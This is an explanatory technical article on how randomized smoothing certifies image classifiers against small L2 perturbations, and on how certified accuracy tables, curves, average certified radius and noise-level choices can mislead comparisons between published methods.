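# How randomized smoothing results are reported and compared, and how certified accuracy and average certified radius can mislead

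## What a certified radius is and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when someone changes the image slightly. It uses an ordinary neural network to classify many copies of the image, each with its own random noise added, and returns the most common answer. It also computes a certified radius for each image, and any change smaller than this radius provably leaves the prediction the same. Researchers compare smoothing methods by summarizing thousands of these radii, and most of the ways a summary can mislead result from how each radius is computed.

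### Perturbations and distance

An attacker can often change an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network assigns a new label. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. Stronger attacks have broken many published defenses, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). It lists randomized smoothing among the few kinds of defense that have held up, along with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and formal verification. Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so a network that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whatever attack produces it.

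"Size" here means L2 distance. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two images, taken over every coordinate (each color channel of each pixel). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 on the 0–255 scale, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

There are two classifiers here, and it is easy to mix them up. The base classifier, f, is the ordinary network. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

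g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

The noise level σ is a setting of the smoothed classifier g and is the same for every image. The certificate applies to g and not to the base classifier, which may be as fragile as any other network.

Write p_A for the probability that f gives the top label to a noisy copy of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, g gives the same label to every input that lies closer to x than

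R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, so Φ⁻¹ takes a share and returns the point with that share to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of zero, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and the radius is zero when p_A = 0.5. As p_A approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows without limit.

To see why the formula holds, suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, which shifts the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. We know only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so consider the worst base classifier that fits this fact, the one that gives label A to as little of the shifted cloud as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, this classifier gives other labels to the points where the shifted cloud is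 densest relative to the original, up to a share 1 − p_A of the original cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

When the boundary is flat, only the direction perpendicular to it matters. If label A holds a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Shifting the cloud by ‖δ‖ straight toward the boundary reduces label A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half exactly when the center of the cloud has not reached the boundary, so ‖δ‖ must be smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

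The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius is the best possible from p_A alone, because for any longer perturbation there is some base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed prediction changes. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, however, and the formula can be far too cautious for them. They construct a case where g returns the same label everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A certified radius is a lower bound on robustness. When it is small, the prediction may be fragile, or p_A may not carry enough information to prove otherwise.

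The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is correct, so it can certify a wrong prediction as robust. Evaluations therefore count the radius as zero when the prediction differs from the true label. When accuracy matters, p_A denotes the probability of the correct label.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, is the most widely used in the literature, according to *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). With the usual settings, it runs as follows.

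1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the guess for the top label.
2. Draw N = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the base classifier gives the guessed label. N is the sampling budget.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. The failure probability α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, abstain: return neither label nor radius.

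The label is guessed from a separate first batch because using the same copies to pick the label and measure its frequency would bias the estimate in favor of whichever label came up unusually often by chance. A hundred copies are enough for the guess because the base classifier usually gives most of them the same label. A wrong guess usually leads only to an abstention, since only the top label can have a probability above one half.

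In step 3, CERTIFY uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A because the raw share of matching labels is higher than the true p_A about half the time. The bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. At any lower p, such a count would be even less likely. For each image, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%, which allows for up to ten overstated radii on average over 10,000 test images.

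CERTIFY abstains on some images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. The full theorem gives the radius as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the top label and p_B is that of the runner-up. CERTIFY uses the worst case, in which one other label has all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose an image's correct label has probability 0.4 and no other label exceeds 0.2. The smoothed classifier labels the image correctly, and at σ = 0.5 the full formula would give a radius of about 0.15, but CERTIFY abstains and the image enters the results with a radius of zero. Cohen and colleagues accept these abstentions because they found that the remaining probability mostly goes to one runner-up.

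### One input by hand

Take one image at σ = 0.5, and suppose the base classifier gives the guessed label to 90,290 of the 100,000 copies. The raw share is 0.9029, and the lower bound comes out at about 0.900. The table in NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* puts Φ⁻¹(0.9) at 1.282. The radius is 0.5 × 1.282 = 0.641, enough to change a single pixel by about 163 on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 5. Other counts lead to other radii in the same way:

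| Matching labels among 100,000 copies (approx.) | Lower bound on p_A | Φ⁻¹ of the bound | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,420 | 0.76 | 0.706 | 0.353 |
| 90,290 | 0.9 | 1.282 | 0.641 |
| 99,100 | 0.99 | 2.326 | 1.163 |
| 99,930 | 0.999 | 3.090 | 1.545 |

The radius is not proportional to the probability. Raising the probability bound from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.382 to the radius, more than the whole radius of an image with a bound of 0.76.

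### The radius ceiling

The table cannot go on forever. The best result CERTIFY can get is that all N copies receive the same label. Even then p_A need not be 1, because a label with a probability slightly below 1 can also win every draw. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability p^N. Setting p^N = α and solving for p gives the lower bound α^(1/N), and so the largest radius that a given σ, N and α can certify is

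σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

With α = 0.001 and N = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 when every sample gets the same label, which is still consistent with a miss rate of about 7 in 100,000. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 3.8, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, or roughly 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues round it up to 4σ. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every possible image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. A larger N raises the limit, but very slowly.

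### Gaussian training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful radius requires one that labels noisy images correctly, and an ordinary network does not. An image from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels in three color channels, or 150,528 coordinates. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves such an image an L2 distance of about 194, a hundred times the ceiling of 1.9 on the certified radius. Noisy images are therefore unlike anything in an ordinary training set. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on specially trained networks among the method's main limitations.

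The simplest remedy is Gaussian training, which adds Gaussian noise to every training image and otherwise trains as usual with cross-entropy loss. Cohen and colleagues justify it on the grounds that minimizing this loss on noisy images approximately maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of p_A for the correct label, summed over the training set. They train with the same σ that the smoothed classifier uses later. When they held the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise, a mismatch lowered the share of test images classified correctly with a given radius, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

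Later training methods add terms or steps meant to produce larger radii. Most comparisons, including those of Sun and colleagues, still use Gaussian training as the baseline.

### One radius per image

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only every hundredth image of the ImageNet validation set, 500 in all. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

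Certification produces one radius per test image, recorded as zero if the smoothed classifier was wrong or CERTIFY abstained. A paper that proposes a new training method has to compare its radii with another method's, and usually neither method is better on every image. Suppose a test set had only three images, and one model's radii were 0.9, 0.9 and 0, while another's were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first model has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, and certifies more images at a radius of 0.8, two against none. At a radius of 0.4, the second model certifies more images, three against two.

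## Drawing and reading a certified accuracy curve

The standard way to compare two lists of radii is to choose a radius r and compute the certified accuracy at r for each, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The certified accuracy curve plots this share against r for one model at one noise level.

### From a list of radii to a curve

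Suppose a test set has ten images, and at σ = 0.5 their radii are 0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.35, 0.64, 0.88, 1.16, 1.55 and 1.90. Six of the ten are at least 0.25, so certified accuracy at 0.25 is 60%. The same count at other radii gives:

| Radius r | Images that reach it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 30% |
| 1.25 | 2 | 20% |
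| 1.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 1.75 | 1 | 10% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% |

The three zeros belong to images that the classifier mislabeled or abstained on. A radius of zero counts as "at least 0", so the entry at r = 0 must include only images with a positive radius.

An image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one, so the curve never rises. It steps down at each image's certified radius, but with thousands of images it looks smooth. The drop between two radii is the share of images whose certified radius lies between them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report 66% at r = 0, 55% at 0.25 and 43% at 0.5. So 11% of the images have a positive radius below 0.25, and another 12% have one between 0.25 and 0.5. Where the curve is steep, many images have similar radii, and a small change in r changes certified accuracy a lot.

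### The value at r = 0

The curve starts at the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images, counting abstentions as errors. This is not the accuracy of the base network, which labels each clean image once and never abstains.

Certified accuracy at r = 0 is also slightly lower than the accuracy a user would get from the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues have another procedure, PREDICT, which takes less computation and returns a label without a radius. PREDICT only requires the most frequent label to be clearly ahead of the runner-up, whereas CERTIFY requires it to have more than half of the noisy copies. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT labeled 69% of images correctly with 10,000 copies per image and abstained on 1%. Certified accuracy at r = 0 was 67%, even though CERTIFY used ten times as many copies. The two-point difference probably comes from images whose correct label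 is the most frequent but doesn't have a majority.

### The sudden fall to zero

At the other end, the curve falls to zero at the radius ceiling, about 3.8σ with the usual settings. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, certified accuracy for a training method called SmoothMix falls from 96.9% at a radius of 0.75 to 0.0% at 1.00. The noise level σ is 0.25, so the ceiling is about 0.95 and no image can have a certified radius of 1.00, however robust the prediction is.

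A zero beyond the ceiling is therefore a result of σ, N and α. The height of the curve just before it drops to zero is more informative. If the curve is still high there, the base classifier gives the correct label to nearly every noisy copy of many images, and a larger sampling budget would probably certify larger radii for some of them. More samples would add little if the curve has already fallen to a few percent.

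### The curve as a distribution of p_A

All the radii on one curve come from the same formula with the same σ. An image whose correct label has an estimated probability p_A (the lower bound that CERTIFY computes) gets the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That radius is at least r when

σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ r, which means Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ r/σ, which means p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ).

The last step applies Φ to both sides, which is allowed because Φ always increases. So, at a fixed noise level,

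certified accuracy at r = the share of test images whose estimated p_A for the correct label is at least Φ(r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, for example, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 is the share of images with an estimated p_A of at least Φ(1) = 0.841. The curve falls to zero by r = 2.0 because that radius requires a p_A of at least Φ(4) = 0.99997, and the highest bound that 100,000 samples can give is 0.99993.

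Sun and colleagues use this relation to compute a certified accuracy curve from a distribution of p_A, and to recover the distribution from a published curve. Anyone can therefore recover it from an old results table without running a network. The curve cannot show how p_A is distributed below one half, because every image in that range has a radius of zero. An image with a p_A of 0.49 looks the same as one with a p_A of 0, although a little more training might give only the first a positive radius.

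The identity holds only for the simplified radius that CERTIFY returns. Some researchers prefer the full formula with the runner-up's probability, which *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes as more accurate, especially at high noise levels. A curve built from those radii does not show the distribution of p_A alone, and it shouldn't share a plot with ordinary curves unless the caption explains the difference.

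### Two curves that cross

Comparing two models is easy if one's curve is above the other's at every radius, but the curves often cross. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) provides a well-documented example in its comparison of two ways of training the base classifier.

One of them is SmoothAdv, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, it searches for a perturbation of L2 size at most ε that maximizes the smoothed classifier's loss, then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The other is MACER, Zhai and colleagues' own method, which uses no attacks. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the smoothed classifier labels a training image correctly but with a radius below a chosen target.

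On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the results were as follows. The second column applies the identity above.

| Radius r | p_A needed | SmoothAdv | MACER | MACER's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 | 50% | 66% | +16 |
| 0.25 | 0.691 | 46% | 60% | +14 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| 1.0 | 0.977 | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.9938 | 33% | 29% | −4 |
| 1.5 | 0.9987 | 29% | 19% | −10 |
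| 1.75 | 0.9998 | 23% | 12% | −11 |

The MACER model classifies most noisy copies of an image correctly for 66% of the images, compared with only half for the SmoothAdv model. But SmoothAdv has almost twice as many images on which practically every copy is classified correctly. MACER is the better choice if the expected perturbations are of size 0.5 and SmoothAdv if they are of size 1.5, so the table can't be used to rank the two models without an expected size.

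Zhai and colleagues write that two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius, so they also report the average certified radius, which is the area under the curve.

### Which radii the table includes

A paper rarely has room for the whole curve, so it prints certified accuracy at a few radii, and the choice of radii can determine which method looks better. A table with columns for radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 shows MACER ahead in every column, while one with columns for 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 shows SmoothAdv ahead in every column. Across all eight columns, MACER is ahead in four, behind in three and tied in one.

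By convention, the columns are 0.25 apart on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 apart on ImageNet. *MACER* uses these steps, and so does *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* five years later. A fixed convention makes it harder to pick favorable columns, but the spacing can still affect which method looks better, because equal steps in r are very unequal steps in p_A. In the table above, four of the eight columns cover only images with a p_A of at least 0.977, the top 2.3% of the probability scale. With columns at p_A = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the radii would be 0, 0.13, 0.26, 0.42 and 0.64, and MACER would have the highest certified accuracy in all five.

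The right spacing depends on what the reader wants to know. Radius is the natural scale for someone worried about an attacker, since it measures how large a perturbation the attacker may make, while probability is more natural for someone who wants to know how the network behaves under noise. The number of columns in which a model wins depends on the spacing, so it is a poor argument for either model.

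### Methods and checkpoints

Each row of the table describes one trained network, and both SmoothAdv and MACER have settings that trade certified accuracy at small radii against certified accuracy at large radii. The table therefore does not show that SmoothAdv is the better method for large radii and MACER the better one for small radii.

Salman and colleagues found that a larger attack limit ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. They trained hundreds of models, and Zhai and colleagues used the one with the largest average certified radius at each noise level as their baseline. At σ = 0.5, that model had ε = 2.0, the largest value in the CIFAR-10 grid, so its curve should be relatively low at small radii and relatively high at large ones.

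MACER can also trade certified accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. Zhai and colleagues raised the target radius from 0.5 to 4 with σ = 0.5, and certified accuracy fell from 70% to 57% at r = 0 but rose from 3% to 17% at r = 1.75. At both radii, the model with the highest target has a certified accuracy about halfway between those of the MACER and SmoothAdv models in the table above.

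In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the crossing almost disappears. Their SmoothAdv model scores 65.3% at r = 0 and 12.9% at r = 1.75, and their MACER model scores 64.7% and 12.0%. The scores differ by less than one point at every tabulated radius. So the crossing in *MACER* is a real difference between two networks, but it is weak evidence about the two training methods in general. A fair comparison of the methods would show several settings of each.

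### Robustness curves and the case against a single threshold

Researchers who study other defenses have argued more formally for whole curves. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed them as a replacement for scores at one perturbation size, which she calls point-wise measures. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed how badly such scores can fail.

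Their toy example has two classifiers that both label every point correctly. An attacker with a budget of ε can fool the first on half of the points and the second on none. With a budget of 2ε, the attacker can still fool the first on only half of the points, but can fool the second on all of them. A theorem in the same paper generalizes this. For any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in one set, and the other is more robust at every budget in the other set.

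The ranking of real networks can also change with the attack limit. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 under attacks that may change every coordinate by up to a fixed limit. Ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error of the four (38%) at a limit of 1/255, but the highest (92%) at 8/255, where the best of the other methods had 73%. Papers in the field routinely use limits in this range, yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes a score at one fixed limit as the standard evaluation, and argues that the full curve should replace it.

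Risse and colleagues measure robustness by running attacks, so their curves can overstate a model's robustness, whereas a certified accuracy curve can understate it. Using only one threshold is also harder to justify for randomized smoothing. Attack-based curves take a lot of extra computation, but CERTIFY returns a radius for each image, so the run that produces one point on the curve produces the whole curve.

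A table can rule out crossings between some adjacent columns because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. Between r = 0 and r = 0.25 in the table above, the MACER curve cannot be lower than 60%, its value at r = 0.25, and the SmoothAdv curve cannot be higher than 50%, its value at r = 0. So the curves cannot cross there. The same check rules out a crossing below 0.75. It fails between 0.75 and 1.0, because MACER could be as low as 38% where SmoothAdv is still at 40%. A reader can apply this check to any table, and if it fails at an important radius, the table needs more columns or a plot.

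When the curves do cross, the comparison depends on which perturbations matter. Risse and colleagues suggest looking at how far apart images of different classes are, because no classifier can be robust at a radius where the regions around two such images overlap. Among the CIFAR-10 images they examined, the closest pair from different classes was 3.61 apart in L2 distance, so regions of radius 1.75 around those two images do not touch. These distances therefore do not rule out any radius in the table above, and the choice has to be based on the application.

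### Error from the size of the test set

A test set is a sample of the images the classifier might meet, and a different sample would give a slightly different curve. If the certified accuracy at some radius is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

When certified accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points on the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified and 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their headline result of 49% on ImageNet at r = 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 53%.

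Salman and colleagues certified the same numbers of images. Their best ImageNet model reached 56% at r = 0.5, seven points higher than Cohen and colleagues' result. If the two figures came from separate samples of 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points and the improvement a little over twice that, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The 56% is also the best of up to 24 models at that radius, and picking the highest of many noisy scores on the same images makes the chosen model look somewhat better than it is.

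Certification itself adds a smaller error. Each radius has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large, so Cohen and colleagues call the published figures approximate certified accuracy. They derive a correction that gives a lower bound on the true certified accuracy of the test set. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers a score of 49% by about one point with 500 images and about a quarter of a point with 10,000. They leave it out of their main results as negligible, which is reasonable next to a standard error of 2.2 points.

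Training is also random. Sun and colleagues trained models with their own method three times, using different random seeds, at each of three noise levels on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 percentage points across noise levels and radii. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but with variation this large, a half-point lead between two single runs is very weak evidence that one method is better.

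Copying a competitor's numbers from another paper can introduce larger differences. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report 77% certified accuracy at r = 0, while Zhai and colleagues report 75% for what they describe as the same model. Rerunning CERTIFY on the same 10,000 images would hardly change the result, so the two papers probably used different images or different versions of the network.

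### Comparing two models on the same images

The standard errors above are too large for comparing two models tested on the same images. Much of the error comes from whether the sample happens to contain easy or difficult images, which affects both models alike. Only the images on which their results differ help show which model is better.

Suppose two models certify 250 and 235 of the same 500 images at some radius, or 50% and 47%. Treated as separate samples, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 3.2 points, and nobody should take it seriously. Now suppose that the per-image results show 230 images that both models certify, 20 that only the better model certifies, and 5 that only the other one does. If n is the number of images and b and c are the two counts of disagreements, the standard error of the difference is

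√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 20, c = 5 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.0 points, so the same 3-point lead is now three standard errors. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The gain depends on how often the models agree. With 100 and 85 disagreements instead of 20 and 5, the lead is still 3 points, but the standard error is 2.7. Both cases give the same two percentages, so readers can't distinguish them from a results table and need the radius of every image.

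*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) evaluates its certificates on all 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a protocol fixed before the model ran on them. The standard error of a certified accuracy near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points. The supplement includes the record for each image, so anyone who certifies another model on the same images can make a paired comparison with this one.

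## Choosing the noise level, and comparing methods across noise levels

The builder of a smoothed classifier chooses its noise level σ, usually 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and this choice can change certified accuracy by tens of percentage points. Comparing two training methods therefore requires a rule for choosing each method's σ. One rule gives every method the same σ, another gives each method its best σ at each radius, and a third tunes σ until all methods have the same clean accuracy (the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images). These rules can rank the same methods differently.

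### What a larger σ gains and loses

The noise level σ affects the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in two ways. A larger σ multiplies the radius for any given p_A, but it also hides more of the image, so p_A falls. Doubling σ increases an image's radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. For example, an image with a p_A of 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. Its radius is larger at σ = 0.5 only if its p_A there is above 0.878, and at σ = 1.0 only if its p_A is above 0.72. Some images meet these conditions and others don't, so the best σ varies between images.

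The effect on a whole test set is easiest to see when the network stays the same. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, made this possible by building the base classifier from two ready-made parts. A diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise, first cleans up the noisy copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels the result. The same two parts work at any σ without retraining. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified such a classifier on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, with these results:

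| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| 0.25 | 73.9% | 62.2% | 39.9% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |

They used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified to about 3.2σ, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three columns.

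The lowest noise level, σ = 0.25, gives the highest certified accuracy up to r = 0.5 but certifies nothing from r = 1.0 onward. At r = 0.75, just below the largest radius it can certify, it is already worse than σ = 0.5, because that radius requires a p_A of 0.9987 at σ = 0.25 but only 0.933 at σ = 0.5. The σ = 1.0 classifier has lower certified accuracy than the σ = 0.5 classifier at every radius that both can certify. Its only advantage is that it still certifies a few percent of the images beyond r = 1.6, and its accuracy at r = 0 is 39 points lower than at σ = 0.25.

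### The same σ for every method

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) describes comparison at a common σ as standard practice. This is the right comparison for a researcher who wants to know how a training method affects a network under a given amount of noise, because at equal σ, N and α, any difference between two curves comes from a difference in p_A.

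Choosing the better classifier is a different problem, because a training method can itself trade clean accuracy for larger radii. If a new method has larger radii and lower clean accuracy than the baseline at the same σ, it may be a real improvement, or it may only have the same effect as raising the baseline's σ. These CIFAR-10 results from Nandi and colleagues include such a case. "Consistency" is Gaussian training with a penalty on predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image.

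| Training | Training σ | Certification σ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.25 | 77.6% | 0.429 |
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 64.2% | 0.508 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.9% | 0.492 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47.0% | 0.531 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 0.545 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.30 | 72.8% | 0.584 |

At σ = 0.25, consistency training gives up about 3 points of clean accuracy for a larger average radius. Comparing it with the Gaussian classifier at σ = 0.50 shows that this is a good trade. That classifier gives up 13 points of clean accuracy and still has a smaller average radius than consistency training at σ = 0.25. So consistency training is better on both measures here, but a reader who only compares rows with equal σ would miss this.

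Comparing methods at equal σ can also rank them wrongly. Nandi and colleagues compared Gaussian with uniform noise for robustness in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). Gaussian noise looks better when both have σ = 0.25, but uniform noise is better when both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 75%.

A network can be certified at a different σ from the one used in training, without retraining, and the table shows that this can raise its average radius. Certifying the Gaussian network trained at σ = 1.00 with σ = 0.80 instead raises its average radius from 0.492 to 0.531 and also raises its clean accuracy. Certifying the consistency network at 0.30 instead of 0.25 raises its average radius from 0.545 to 0.584 but lowers its clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

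Nandi and colleagues conclude that matching the training and certification noise levels is not always best, contrary to the advice of Cohen and colleagues. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. Lowering the certification σ to 0.80 changes the balance between accuracy and radius, so the result should be compared with a network both trained and certified at 0.80, but they don't include one. Another of their experiments mostly supports the advice of Cohen and colleagues. When they kept the certification σ fixed and trained with about a third more noise, clean accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points at all three noise levels, and the average radius fell at two of them.

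A comparison can depend on how well the baseline's certification σ is chosen. Nandi and colleagues propose training on a sum of Gaussian and uniform noise. At a certification σ of 1.00, this gives an average radius of 0.592, compared with 0.492 for Gaussian training, with almost equal clean accuracies (45.7% and 45.9%). Certifying the Gaussian baseline at σ = 0.80 instead shrinks the lead from 0.100 to 0.061, and the baseline's clean accuracy is then 1.3 points higher than the new method's. The new method might also gain from tuning, so a fair comparison would tune both.

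### The best σ at each radius

Many papers avoid choosing one σ by reporting, for each radius, the highest certified accuracy over several noise levels. The result is a best-σ-per-radius row. Cohen and colleagues summarize their ImageNet results this way:

| Radius r | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
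| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

For radius 2.0, the published table lists σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57%. This must be a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is about 1.9. Carlini and colleagues list the same result with a clean accuracy of 44%, which is that of the σ = 1.00 classifier.

The certified accuracies 49, 37, 19 and 12 come from more than one classifier, although they can look like points on a single curve. The σ = 0.25 classifier certifies nothing at 1.0 or beyond, and the σ = 0.50 classifier certifies nothing at 2.0. Only the σ = 1.00 classifier reaches all four radii, and it cannot have 49% at r = 0.5 because it labels only 44% of the unperturbed images correctly. Moving along the row lowers clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, which readers can't see when a paper prints only the certified accuracies.

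Sun and colleagues, who wrote the critique of the average certified radius, defend this convention because a user fixes the radius first. Someone who needs protection up to 0.5 deploys the σ = 0.25 classifier and never uses the others, so the entry at 0.5 is the figure they need. For such a user, tuning σ is no different from tuning any other setting. Each entry in the row separately shows how well the method can do at that radius.

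But some users don't know which radius they need. The owner of a public image service does not know how large a perturbation an attacker will use, and has to choose σ before any image arrives. With σ = 0.25, the service has no guarantee against a perturbation of size 1.0, and with σ = 1.00, it mislabels or abstains on more than half of ordinary images. The row shows neither fact, so this user needs the full curve of each classifier, as does anyone who cares about several radii at once.

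Printing the clean accuracy next to each entry solves part of the problem. Carlini and colleagues take the best result over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, for their own method and for earlier ones, and put the clean accuracy of the chosen classifier in parentheses. For their own method on ImageNet, certified accuracy is 71.1% (82.8%) at r = 0.5, 54.3% (77.1%) at 1.0, 38.1% (77.1%) at 1.5, 29.5% (60.0%) at 2.0 and 13.1% (60.0%) at 3.0. From the clean accuracies, a reader can see that the row comes from three classifiers and where it switches between them.

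The parentheses can also change the verdict on a comparison. At r = 1.5, an earlier method called DRT certifies 39.8% of the images and the diffusion-based method 38.1%, which makes DRT look slightly better. But the clean accuracy is 49.8% for DRT and 77.1% for the diffusion-based method. Few users would give up 27 points of ordinary accuracy for less than 2 points at one radius. (The diffusion-based method also benefits from extra training data, so this compares two finished classifiers rather than two training ideas.)

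A best-σ row also depends on how many noise levels a paper tries, since adding a level can raise an entry but never lower it. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the best entry at r = 1.75 is 7.3%, from σ = 1.0, because that radius is slightly above the largest that σ = 0.5 can certify. A classifier at σ = 0.6 could certify radii up to 1.9 and might well do better. Carlini and colleagues explain that earlier papers used only three levels because of the computation required, and note that a diffusion model can be used at other levels without training a new denoiser. If one method is tested at ten noise levels and another at three, part of the difference between their rows may come from the extra levels.

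### Picking winners on the test set

Salman and colleagues take the selection much further. Their main tables give the best certified accuracy at each radius over a grid that varies σ, the attack limit ε, the number of attack steps and the number of noise samples in training. Neighboring entries can therefore differ in how the network was trained as well as in σ. They report clean accuracies in an appendix. One of their figures separates the levels of selection by plotting the best result over all experiments, the best result for each σ, and the curve of one representative model for each σ. Only the curves of the representative models show classifiers that someone could deploy.

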